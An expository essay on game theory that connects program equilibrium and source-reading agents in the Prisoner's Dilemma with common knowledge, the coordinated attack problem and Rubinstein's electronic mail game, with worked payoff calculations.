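# Common Knowledge of Code Visibility and the Electronic Mail Game

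## What are source-reading agents, and what is common knowledge?

A source-reading agent is a computer program that reads the source code of the program it faces before choosing its action. Game theorists have studied such programs since the 1980s, mainly because two of them can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard theory predicts that two ordinary players will not. In philosophy and economics, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Theorists care about common knowledge because some forms of coordination appear to fail when even a distant level of this sequence is missing. The best-known example is the electronic mail game, in which two players try to act together through messages that occasionally get lost.

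Common knowledge matters for source-reading agents because a program that cooperates based on another program's code takes a risk if the other program cannot see its code. The usual models exclude this risk by assumption.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the game with caps. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Both prefer two caps to one, and any cap to none. Without seeing the other's decision, each must decide whether to give the cap away (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The payoffs are 3 for ending up with both caps, 2 for only the cap you wanted, 0 for only the cap you started with, and −1 for no cap. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

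| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Bill defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (here 3), R for mutual cooperation (2), P for mutual defection (0) and S for cooperating against a defector (−1). Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Rose gives her cap away, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by keeping his and −1 by giving it. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both keep their caps and get 0, although each would get 2 if both gave. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

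Bill would happily give up his cap on condition that Rose gives up hers. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) point out in *Program equilibrium* that it has always been difficult to say precisely what such a conditional commitment is when both players move once and at the same time.

### Programs as players

Computer programs offer a way to make it precise. In a program game, Bill and Rose each submit a program instead of choosing an action. The programs receive each other's source code, each outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and Bill and Rose collect the payoffs from the table. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz also defined a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the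 choice of programs. It is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

He was not the first to see what followed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already described a program that cooperates only with itself. As the article went to press, Howard added a note that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also lists a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein, who devised the electronic mail game. The program is now usually called CliqueBot, a name given by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

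A program can check whether a rival has the same text without containing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard does this by writing the program in two halves. The first gives the instructions, and the second repeats them inside quotation marks. The instructions direct the machine to check that the rival program begins with the quoted text and then continues with that text in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

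Suppose Rose has submitted CliqueBot, and Bill is deciding what to submit.

- If he submits CliqueBot too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and he gets 2.
- If he submits a program that always defects, Rose's program finds a different text and defects. He gets 0.
- If he submits a program that always cooperates, Rose's program again finds a different text and defects. He gets −1.
- If he submits anything else, however clever, Rose's program still defects, so he gets 0 or −1.

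If Bill switches to another program, the best he can get is P, which is less than R. He can get 3 only by defecting while Rose's program cooperates, and it cooperates only with an exact copy of CliqueBot. The argument that defection is better whatever the other player does holds for actions taken separately. It fails for programs because Bill's choice of program changes what Rose's program does.

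Howard pictured a tournament with five programs that always defect and five copies of his self-recognising program, each playing every other once. With the payoffs above, a defector scores 0 in all nine of its games, while a self-recogniser scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 0 against the rest, for a total of 8. The program game still has a bad equilibrium as well as the good one, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies in the original game can produce, provided each player gets at least the payoff that the others cannot prevent.

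CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Howard noticed that if two copies differ by only a few extra spaces in one line, they will defect against each other although they do the same thing. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, pointed out that CliqueBots therefore need some coordination beyond the exchange of code, since their programmers must somehow have settled on the same text. Comparing behaviour would be better, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, as van der Hoek and colleagues note. Running the other program to see what it does also fails, because if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

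FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues presented in 2014, avoids both obstacles. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The other program can therefore be written in a different programming language and look nothing like FairBot, as long as someone could prove from its code that it cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. A practical version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), looks only for proofs up to a fixed length.

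Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable, and so is FairBot if its proof system proves only true statements.

### Knowing that others know

Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, sets out the standard definitions. A group has mutual knowledge of order 1 of some fact when everyone in the group knows it. It has mutual knowledge of order 2 when everyone knows that everyone knows it. In general, mutual knowledge of order n means that everyone knows that the group has mutual knowledge of order n − 1. Common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every finite order. (A weaker relative, common p-belief, replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p".)

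Lederman illustrates the levels with a story from the philosopher Daniel Greco. A professor has her students play a game. Without consulting one another, they each write down the name of a US state. If they all write the same one, and it is not the state they are in, everyone gets $10. Before they start, the professor whispers to each student that she grew up in Maine and that she is telling the whole class. But she adds that this student is the only one to hear that she is telling everyone, and that each of the others thinks they alone know where she grew up.

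If the students believe the professor, they all know that she is from Maine, so order 1 holds. They all know that they all know it, so order 2 holds. Order 3 fails, because each student believes that the others do not know that everyone knows. The missing level could easily cost them the money. A student deciding whether to write "Maine" has to guess what the others will write. As far as she can tell, the others each think that no one else has heard about Maine, so they have no special reason to write it, and she has little reason to write it either. If the professor had told the whole class aloud, "Maine" would have been the obvious answer.

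Some philosophers have rejected the concept of common knowledge on the ground that a finite mind could not hold an infinite tower of knowledge. Lederman finds this objection weak. He believes, for every whole number above zero, that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly that many times, and holding these infinitely many beliefs takes him no effort. Public events can produce the whole tower with similarly little effort. Suppose everyone hears an announcement that makes it plain that everyone hears it. Then everyone knows of the announcement. Anyone who knows of it can infer this, so everyone knows that everyone knows of it, and the step can be repeated indefinitely.

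People may not actually reason through so many layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Lederman cites experiments in which people did no better than chance at remembering reports with six layers of "she thinks that he thinks". He suggests that stories like the professor's may seem convincing partly because they are hard to follow.

### What the rules take for granted

Howard's article suggests where common knowledge enters the program game. He starts from the classical assumption that the players are rational, that each knows the other is, that each knows the other knows, and so on. He then assumes instead that the players know each other's algorithms and no longer need to know that the other is rational. His new wording omits the "and so on", but the rules of the game still include it.

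In Tennenholtz's set-up, the players write programs in an agreed language, and one shared computer runs both programs with access to both files. No file can be lost, and no program can receive an old version. In the usual formal treatment, a person knows a fact when it holds in every situation that she cannot rule out. If the model contains no situation in which the code fails to arrive, then each player knows that it arrives, knows that the other knows this, and so on at every higher level, even if nobody states the assumption. Game theorists treat the rules of a game as common knowledge by convention, and here the rules include perfect visibility of the code.

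Players plausibly rely on this when they decide what to submit. Bill submits CliqueBot because he expects Rose's program to see his code and recognise it. He also has to expect that Rose has submitted CliqueBot, which makes sense for her only if she expects his program to see her code.

Some researchers who work with these models acknowledge that the assumption is strong. LaVictoire and colleagues write that read access to source code would be unusual even among artificial agents, and they defend it as a limiting case to start from. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard condition "full transparency" and relaxes it by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. This relaxes the assumption only partly, because the set of possible programs remains common knowledge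 and a fixed rule of the game determines which distribution each program gets. A player may not know which program the other side submitted, but can still work out exactly what information that program received about the player's own.

### Three doubts

Without the guarantee, several things can go wrong. The most basic is that my code may not be read at all. Suppose Bill and Rose both submit CliqueBot, and Rose's code reaches Bill's program but Bill's code never reaches Rose's. Bill's program finds a match and cooperates. Rose's program has nothing to compare with its own text, so it finds no match and defects. Bill gets −1 and Rose gets 3, although neither tried to cheat. CliqueBot's protection against exploitation therefore depends on the code being delivered as well as on the program itself. A reading failure is a case like this, where a program receives no code and can tell that it received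 none.

An agent can also misread code, meaning that the code arrives with errors, or arrives intact but leads to a wrong conclusion, and no one notices. One space added in transit is enough to make CliqueBot misread a program. An agent that judges programs by what they would do can also misread one by reasoning wrongly about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could tell from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when all the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models may have quite different error rates. The task was also simpler in one respect than a program game, because the opponent's behaviour was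 fixed and did not depend on reading any code.

A player can also doubt whether the other side knows what the player knows. Both codes may arrive intact, both programs may read them correctly, and Bill may even have learned that his code got through, but Rose may still not know that he has learned it. Nobody has made a mistake, and a complete log of the transmission would show no fault. The players lack a level of knowledge, as with the students and Maine, and they can still doubt the next level after settling any number of them.

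Suppose two players' programs would cooperate under the standard rules, but code sometimes fails to arrive, programs sometimes misread it, or neither player can be sure how much the other knows about these failures. Must it be common knowledge that each program's code is visible and correctly read before the two can cooperate, or is something weaker enough, such as a few levels of mutual knowledge or a shared belief that this is very likely? If a single missing level can undo cooperation, does it do so for every kind of program and every set of payoffs, or only for some?

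## Why can messages over an unreliable channel not produce common knowledge, and what can?

Bill and Rose cannot settle all their doubts by sending more messages. If Rose's program confirms that Bill's code has arrived, Bill knows it did. But the confirmation can get lost too, so Rose has to wonder whether Bill received it. Computer scientists ran into this problem in the 1970s and proved that no number of confirmations solves it.

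The usual illustration of this impossibility is a story about two generals, called the coordinated attack problem. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, trace the problem to a 1975 conference paper on network communications by Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber, and credit Jim Gray with formalising it in his 1978 notes on database operating systems. It was the first problem in distributed computing (the study of separate machines that work together by exchanging messages) to be proved unsolvable.

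### The two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both divisions attack at the same time, they win. If only one attacks, it loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night he gets through every time. How long will the generals need to agree on an attack?

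The two generals will never agree to attack. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, and he knows that B will stay put without it, so A will not attack yet. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B has the message, but B does not know that his confirmation got through. B also knows that A will not move without it, so B will not attack either. If A confirms the confirmation, A does not know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds exactly one level of knowledge: after the first, B knows of the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows; and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows.

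This only shows that one way of exchanging messages fails. A cleverer scheme might use several messengers at once, or a timetable agreed in advance. Yemini and Cohen ruled out all such schemes in 1979 with an induction on the number of messages, which Halpern and Moses retell. It needs four assumptions:

- Any message may get lost, and from any moment on, all later messages may get lost as well.
- If no message ever arrives, neither general attacks.
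- Whenever one general attacks, so does the other, without exception.
- A general's decision depends only on what he has seen so far, including the time on his clock. He does not toss coins.

Suppose there is a scheme under which the generals sometimes attack. Of all the possible nights on which they attack, pick one with the fewest delivered messages, and suppose that at least one message arrived that night. Say the last to arrive went from A to B. A received nothing after that, so he saw exactly what he would have seen if that message had been lost and no later one had arrived. A therefore attacks on that other night too, and so does B, since neither general ever attacks alone. But one fewer message arrives on that night, which contradicts our choice of a night with the fewest. So the fewest must be zero. The generals do not attack when no messages arrive, so they never attack.

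Halpern and Moses show that the generals can meet all four conditions only by never attacking. The main reason is the third condition, which requires certainty. A scheme under which the generals attack together 999 times in 1,000 violates that condition just as much as one that fails half the time.

### Halpern and Moses's general result

Halpern and Moses explained the generals' failure by first showing that, under any scheme that meets the conditions, the generals would have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attacked. Suppose both are attacking. A's decision depends only on what he has seen, so he also attacks in every situation that looks the same to him. B attacks in all those situations too, because neither ever attacks alone. So A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it for the same reason. Both generals can work out that whenever both attack, both know it. So both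 know that both know it, and so on without end.

They then proved that messages cannot supply that common knowledge. Their theorem covers any group of machines (or generals) in which it is always possible that no further message will arrive, and in which a machine that hears nothing has to allow for the possibility that none of its own messages arrived. In such a group, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge had no message arrived by then. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, even without messages. But the attack cannot become common knowledge, because without messages there is no attack.

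Not every joint task needs common knowledge. Halpern and Moses contrast the generals with the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, and the children answer at the same time. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both already knew what their father announced, since each could see the other's mud. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because if her forehead were clean, Bob would see no mud. After the announcement, she can reason that if she were clean, Bob would say yes to the first question. He says no, so she must be muddy, and she says yes to the second question. Bob reasons in the same way.

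With k muddy children, the order of mutual knowledge required is exactly k, so two muddy children need order 2. For the generals, no finite order is enough. Even if their first hundred messages arrive, giving them a great many levels of knowledge about the plan, they still cannot attack.

It is tempting to blame the infinite length of the tower. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, argue that this is a mistake. A real computer can be in only finitely many states, and Fischer and Immerman had shown that for such machines common knowledge amounts to mutual knowledge of some sufficiently high finite order. The impossibility theorem applies to these machines as well. So for them there is a particular finite level that messages over an unreliable channel cannot reach, roughly the point at which the machines can no longer count the levels. (Lederman has objected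 on different grounds: the proof shows what generals who demand certainty can achieve, and it takes further assumptions about their rationality to conclude that sensible generals would stay in camp.)

### Messages that always arrive

Common knowledge can fail to arise even when no message is ever lost. Halpern and Moses proved that messages cannot produce it if delivery time has no upper limit. Even with an upper limit, messages cannot produce it if the delivery time is still uncertain.

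Their example has two processors, R2 and D2. It is common knowledge that every message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after a fixed delay, say one second. At noon R2 sends a message that does not mention the time.

The message may take a second to arrive, so R2 can be sure that D2 has it only at one second past noon. As far as D2 knows, the message may have come immediately, so D2 must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that R2 is sure. But the message may have arrived as late as one second past noon, so R2 cannot be sure that D2 has finished waiting until two seconds past noon. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second. After a minute there have been sixty rounds, but common knowledge would take infinitely many. Fagin and colleagues point out that this is still true if the uncertainty is only a nanosecond, although the rounds then pass faster.

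Either of two small changes solves the problem. If delivery always takes exactly one second, the message becomes common knowledge at one second past noon. The same happens if R2 and D2 share a clock and R2 writes "sent at noon" in the message, even though the delay is still uncertain. In both cases the two processors gain common knowledge at the same moment. They must, because when a fact is common knowledge everyone knows that it is, so neither processor can have common knowledge before the other.

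Because real clocks drift and real networks vary in speed, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, machines in practice can never acquire common knowledge of anything new. The same is true of people. The muddy children, for example, do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

For source-reading agents, message delay is less of a problem than message loss. The generals have to attack at the same moment, but two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma only have to choose the same action, and they can do so at different times. Halpern and Moses show that when every message arrives within a known time window, machines can reach a state weaker than common knowledge, in which everyone learns the fact within that window, everyone learns within it that everyone does, and so on. This is enough for actions that only have to happen within the window. But if messages can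 be lost, no scheme under which the generals ever attack can guarantee even that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

### Settling for high probability

The generals can have a high probability of attacking together. Halpern and Moses mention this in passing and leave the details to the reader. Suppose the enemy catches each messenger with probability one in ten, independently of the others. A sends ten messengers with the same order and attacks at dawn whatever happens. B attacks if at least one messenger reaches him. A attacks alone only if the enemy catches all ten, and the probability of that is one in ten billion.

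This works because the losses are random. An enemy who chooses which messengers to stop can stop all ten, so that A attacks alone every time. Varghese and Lynch (1996) found a scheme that uses a secret random number to cope with such an enemy. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum describe the scheme for any number of machines, but it is easiest to follow with two generals.

Each general starts either ready or not ready. Each sends the other one message per round for a fixed number of rounds, R, and then decides whether to attack. If either general is not ready, neither may attack. If both are ready and every message arrives, both must attack. In all other cases, the probability that exactly one of them attacks must stay below a small limit. The enemy chooses which messages to stop without reading them.

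Before the first round, A randomly picks a key, a whole number from 1 to R with each equally likely, and includes it in his messages. Each general also keeps track of his information level, which starts at 0. He reaches level 1 when he hears from the other general, level 2 when he learns that the other has reached level 1, and so on. At the end, a general attacks if he knows that both are ready, he knows the key, and his level is at least as high as the key. Otherwise he stays in camp.

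The two levels can never differ by more than one, since a general reaches level 5 only by learning that the other has reached level 4. Suppose there are ten rounds and both generals are ready. The enemy lets everything through for four rounds, so both are at level 4. In the fifth round A's message gets through, but B's does not, and after that the enemy stops everything. B finishes at level 5 and A at level 4. What they do depends on the key:

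| Key | A (level 4) | B (level 5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | attacks | attacks | 40% |
| 5 | stays | attacks | 10% |
| 6 to 10 | stays | stays | 50% |

If the enemy knew that the key was 5, he could arrange this outcome every time. Because he doesn't, he has to guess the level at which to separate the generals. He guesses correctly with probability 1/R, which is 10% with ten rounds and 1% with a hundred.

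Varghese and Lynch also proved that no scheme could push the risk of disagreement below 1/(R + 1), slightly less than the 1/R they had achieved. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum close this gap by raising the lower limit to 1/R. Their argument is a probabilistic version of the proof that removes one message at a time. Suppose both generals are ready and accept a risk of disagreement of at most d. If no messages arrive, a general attacks with probability 0, because the other might not be ready. If every message arrives, he attacks with probability 1. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum link these two cases by a chain of intermediate ones, in which each case looks the same to one of the generals as the case before it.

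A general who cannot tell two cases apart attacks with the same probability in both. Within any single case, the two generals' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most d, the highest probability of disagreement allowed. One general's probability can therefore rise by at most d in each of the chain's R stages, so getting from 0 to 1 requires d to be at least 1/R. If the generals must never disagree, d is 0 and the probability of attacking can never rise above 0.

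Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove what an information level measures, using the fact that describes the generals' starting positions, for instance that both are ready. A general is at level n exactly when he knows that this fact is mutual knowledge of order n − 1 but does not know that it is mutual knowledge of order n, where order 0 just means that the fact is true. So the generals in this scheme act on a finite depth of shared knowledge, but the depth they need changes at random from night to night, and neither they nor the enemy can tell in advance which level will matter.

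The limit of 1/R depends on how much power the enemy has. If he has to let at least one message through in every round, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show only that the risk is at least a constant times 3^−R, and they do not present a scheme that reaches this limit. Since 3^R is 59,049 after ten rounds, much safer schemes may be possible.

### Public events

People often seem to acquire common knowledge without sending endless confirmations. Halpern and Moses give two explanations from Clark and Marshall's work on conversation. First, members of a community share some knowledge because they belong to it. For example, all licensed drivers know what a red light means. Second, people who are together when something happens can see it and see each other seeing it. The muddy children's father relied on the children being together. If he had told each child the same thing in private, without the others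 noticing, it would not have helped them, just as a whisper about Maine was of little use to the professor's students.

For machines, belonging to a community corresponds to having information installed before joining the network. Being present together is harder to imitate with messages. Fagin and colleagues show that an event everyone registers at the same moment, such as a handshake or a shared clock's tick, is common knowledge as soon as it occurs, and that no fact can become common knowledge without some simultaneous change in what everyone has registered.

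Taken literally, this requirement is implausibly strict. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, observe that because internet delays fluctuate, nothing new that anyone says in an online meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. Looking each other in the eye while shaking hands does not make a deal common knowledge either, because human perception has small, uncertain delays. Yet it is hard to see why people in these situations should act differently than they would with common knowledge.

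Halpern and Moses had already suggested, as part of an answer, that treating a fact as common knowledge slightly too early is often harmless. R2 could treat the message as common knowledge from the moment of sending it, and would be wrong for at most a second. Distributed databases routinely work this way, and their sites may disagree briefly after each transaction.

Gonczarowski and Moses prefer to change the definition of common knowledge. The usual definition concerns what everybody knows at a single instant. Theirs ties each person's knowledge to an event in that person's own experience. When Alice sends Bob a letter, she knows that he will know its content when he receives it. When Bob receives it, he knows that Alice knew this when she sent it, and so on. These moments need not coincide. One of their examples is a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes between seven and eight hours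 to arrive. If pigeons always arrive safely, the note is common knowledge between the sender as she releases the pigeon and the recipient as it lands.

Their definition requires what they call co-occurrence rather than simultaneity. Two events co-occur when, in every possible course of events, either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does. They prove that sending and receiving a message make its content common knowledge, in their sense, if and only if the two co-occur.

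They illustrate the practical difference with another pair of generals, who want to attack at sundown if conditions are right. Each needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither wants to prepare for nothing. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be right and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the usual definition, the good news does not become common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Yet if the first general prepares after sending the emissary and the second prepares when the emissary arrives, neither has any reason to do otherwise. Under the new definition, the news becomes common knowledge early enough for both to prepare.

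Gonczarowski and Moses defend applying the name "common knowledge" to a weaker state by arguing that it still has consequences that no finite number of levels of knowledge can produce. One is a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that people who start from the same beliefs cannot have common knowledge that their current estimates of a probability differ. The new definition still does not give the original generals common knowledge, because a messenger can disappear, so sending can happen without receiving and the two do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses note that it gives no common knowledge in the electronic mail game either, for the same reason.

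### A referee and a mailbox

There are two ways for Bill's program and Rose's program to read each other's code.

In one, Bill and Rose give their programs to a referee. While they both watch, the referee loads the files onto one computer, gives each program the other's file, and runs them. This is essentially Tennenholtz's shared computer, except that the players watch the procedure. Bill sees Rose's program receive his code, and he sees that Rose sees it too. If the referee explained the procedure to both of them together before they wrote their programs, they already had common knowledge of it when they chose what to submit. Telling each of them separately would not have given them common knowledge.

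Suppose Bill and Rose both know from the start that the referee runs the programs only if she has both files, and otherwise cancels the game. Then either each program reads the other's code or neither does. The two readings co-occur, so it is common knowledge in Gonczarowski and Moses's sense that both take place, even if Bill and Rose live on different continents and the referee runs one program an hour after the other.

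In the other arrangement there is no referee. Bill's agent and Rose's agent run on separate machines, mail each other their code over a network that sometimes loses messages, and then act independently. Cooperating now corresponds to attacking, and cooperating with a defector corresponds to attacking alone. Suppose both agents defect when no code arrives, as CliqueBot does. The generals' proof then applies almost unchanged. However many receipts the agents exchange, and however they arrange them, they cannot sometimes cooperate and also be certain that neither will ever cooperate while the other defects. Nor can any number of receipts make it common knowledge that both codes have arrived, because this would be false if no message had arrived.

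If the network is slow but certain to deliver every file, and each agent waits for the other's code before it acts, then sending and reading co-occur, as with the pigeon. But if the agents have to act by a deadline that a file might miss, an agent that has to choose before the file arrives is in the same position as one whose file got lost.

On a network that loses messages at random, the agents can send many copies of their code, as the general with ten messengers did. Each extra copy makes it less likely that one agent reads the other's code while its own goes unread. If the network loses one message in a hundred, independently of the rest, and each agent sends three copies, a given agent's code fails to arrive only once in a million games. More copies would make this rarer but never impossible. An agent that demands certainty should therefore still refuse to cooperate, while one that weighs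 probabilities against payoffs might cooperate.

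## Why does coordination fail in the electronic mail game after any number of receipts?

Weighing probabilities against payoffs does not always help either. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who are willing to take a risk on each other, and whose computers exchange receipts for as long as the network delivers them. In equilibrium the players never take that risk together, no matter how many receipts arrive.

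### The game

Each player has a safe action and a risky one, and the world can be in one of two states. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) illustrates this with a trip to the cinema. Suppose there is a good film tonight, either on television or at the cinema. Bill and Rose each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stay home (the safe action) or go to the cinema (the risky one). If both choose the place with the good film, each gets M. Anyone who goes to the cinema alone loses L, whatever is showing.

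| | Good film on television | Good film at the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay home | M each | 0 each |
| Both go | 0 each | M each |
| Only one goes | −L for the one who goes, 0 for the other | −L for the one who goes, 0 for the other |

L is greater than M, and the good film is more often on television than at the cinema. The examples below use M = 2, L = 3 and a 60% chance that the good film is on television.

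Only Rose finds out where the good film is. If it is at the cinema, her computer automatically sends a message to Bill's. If it is on television, her computer sends nothing. When Bill's computer gets the message, it automatically returns a receipt, Rose's computer then sends a receipt for the receipt, and so on. The network loses each message with probability ε, independently of the others, and the exchange stops at the first loss. With ε = 0.01, 99 messages get through on average. Each player then looks at a screen showing how many messages their own computer has sent, and decides what to do.

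These counts measure knowledge in the same way as the generals' deliveries. If Rose's count is 2, she knows that Bill knows about the film, and if Bill's count is 2, he knows that she knows that he knows about it.

Rubinstein's one assumption about behaviour is that Rose stays home when the good film is on television. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which Bill and Rose stay home every night, whatever their counts.

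### The induction

The proof starts with the player who has received no messages. Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a compact version.

Suppose Bill's count is 0. Either the good film is on television and Rose's computer sent nothing, or the film is at the cinema and her message got lost. The first has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so Bill thinks the film is about 99.3% likely to be on television. Rose stays home when it is, so staying home is worth at least 1.99 to him. Going is worth at most −2.97, even if Rose always goes when the good film is at the cinema, so Bill stays home.

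Now suppose Rose's count is 1. She knows that the good film is at the cinema, so staying home is worth 0 to her whatever Bill does. Her computer sent a message and no receipt came back. Either the network lost her message, which had probability ε, or it delivered her message and lost Bill's receipt, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that it lost her message is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε).

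This probability is 1/(2 − ε), which is 0.5025 when ε = 0.01 and more than one half for any ε above 0. Both explanations involve one lost message, but the second also requires an earlier message to have arrived, which makes it slightly less likely.

A more reliable network does not change this. Before Rose hears anything, she has good reason to think that her message will arrive. But if she gets no receipt, either her message or Bill's receipt was lost, and the two are about equally likely. If the network loses one message in a million, Rose will almost always get a receipt. When she doesn't, there is still slightly more than an even chance that Bill never got her message.

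If Bill never heard from her, his count is 0 and he stays home. So even if Bill would certainly go with a count of 1, going is worth at most

0.5025 × (−3) + 0.4975 × 2 ≈ −0.51

to Rose. She does better by staying home and getting 0.

Next, suppose Bill's count is 1. He has Rose's message, so he knows about the film, and his computer has sent a receipt. Either the receipt got lost, in which case Rose's count is 1 and she stays home, or it arrived and her reply got lost, in which case her count is 2. The probabilities are again 0.5025 and 0.4975, so going is worth at most −0.51 and Bill stays home. The same calculation applies to Rose with a count of 2, to Bill with a count of 2, and to every higher count. If Rose's count is 50, she knows that Bill has received at least 49 messages, but his count may be 49, in which case he stays home by the earlier steps. Game theorists call this kind of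 induction an unravelling.

The induction depends on L being greater than M. Suppose instead that M = 3 and L = 2, and that Rose's count is again 1. If Bill goes whenever he gets her message, going is worth 0.5025 × (−2) + 0.4975 × 3 ≈ +0.49 to her, so she goes. There is then an equilibrium in which Rose goes whenever the good film is at the cinema and Bill goes whenever he has received any message. They miss each other only when the first message is lost. Staying home every night is also still an equilibrium, since neither wants to go alone.

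The unravelling passes from one count to the next exactly when L > (1 − ε)M, which is very slightly weaker than L > M. The result is less delicate when the gap between the two payoffs is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through an example with M = 2 and L = 4, where the expected payoff from going is below −1 at every step, however reliable the network.

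### Players who do not demand certainty

Unlike the generals, who each need to be certain that the other will attack, Bill and Rose would each go to the cinema when M = 2 and L = 3 if the other were at least 60% likely to be there.

Coordination fails because no count can be the lowest at which a player acts. Suppose the players agree to act only once they reach some minimum count. When a player has just reached it, the other is slightly more likely than not to be one step behind. The player is therefore at most 49.75% sure that the other will act, but needs to be 60% sure. The same problem arises at any higher minimum.

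Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, attribute the failure to the players choosing their own actions after seeing their messages. In their version, only the first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared, and an attack on a prepared enemy always fails. Suppose the payoff is 1 for victory and −10 for a failed attack, the enemy is prepared one night in five, and one message in a hundred is lost. If both generals were sure to obey a commander's orders, the best orders would have the first attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attack if he receives at least one message. The average payoff would be 0.712, compared with 0.8 under perfect communication. Making the first general wait for a confirmation would lower it to about 0.705.

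Once the generals choose for themselves, the first has a reason to disobey when no confirmation comes. Rose would have the same reason if she and Bill had agreed that she would go to the cinema whenever the good film is showing and he would go if he got her message. On nights when the film is showing, this plan is worth an average of 1.95 to her and 1.98 to him. But on about 2% of those nights she gets no receipt, and going is then worth −0.51 to her, so she can raise her overall average by about 0.01 by staying home in that case. Bill can foresee this, so when he gets her message, he has to worry that his receipt got lost and she is at home. He therefore wants a receipt for his receipt. Because neither will pass up a gain of about 0.01, they both end up with 0.

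According to Morris and Shin, this failure requires that the players cannot commit themselves in advance and that they have different objectives. The generals' objectives differ because each would much rather the other attacked alone than do so himself. Suppose that Bill and Rose both lose 3 whenever only one of them goes. If Rose has no receipt and Bill goes whenever he gets her message, going is still worth −0.51 to her, but staying home is now worth −1.49, because Bill may be at the cinema without her. She goes, and the unravelling stops at Bill's count of 0. Morris and Shin show that with shared losses like these, the generals have an equilibrium in which they nearly always attack together, under any system of messages, as long as the enemy is unlikely enough to be prepared.

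### How the receipts do harm

If Rose's computer sent one message and Bill's sent no receipt, the two would have little trouble coordinating. Rose would be 99% sure that Bill had her message, nothing later would make her less sure, and her expected payoff from going would be 1.95. Morris and Shin call generals who rely on endless confirmations "exceptionally foolish", and show that with a single unconfirmed message there is an equilibrium in which the generals almost always attack when they should.

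Receipts usually make Rose more confident, since 98% of the time she gets one and becomes certain that Bill knows. The other 2% of the time no receipt arrives, and her confidence that Bill knows falls from 99% to just under 50%. She cannot ignore the missing receipt, because she sees her count before she decides, and Bill knows that she sees it. In Rubinstein's game the players also cannot turn the receipts off.

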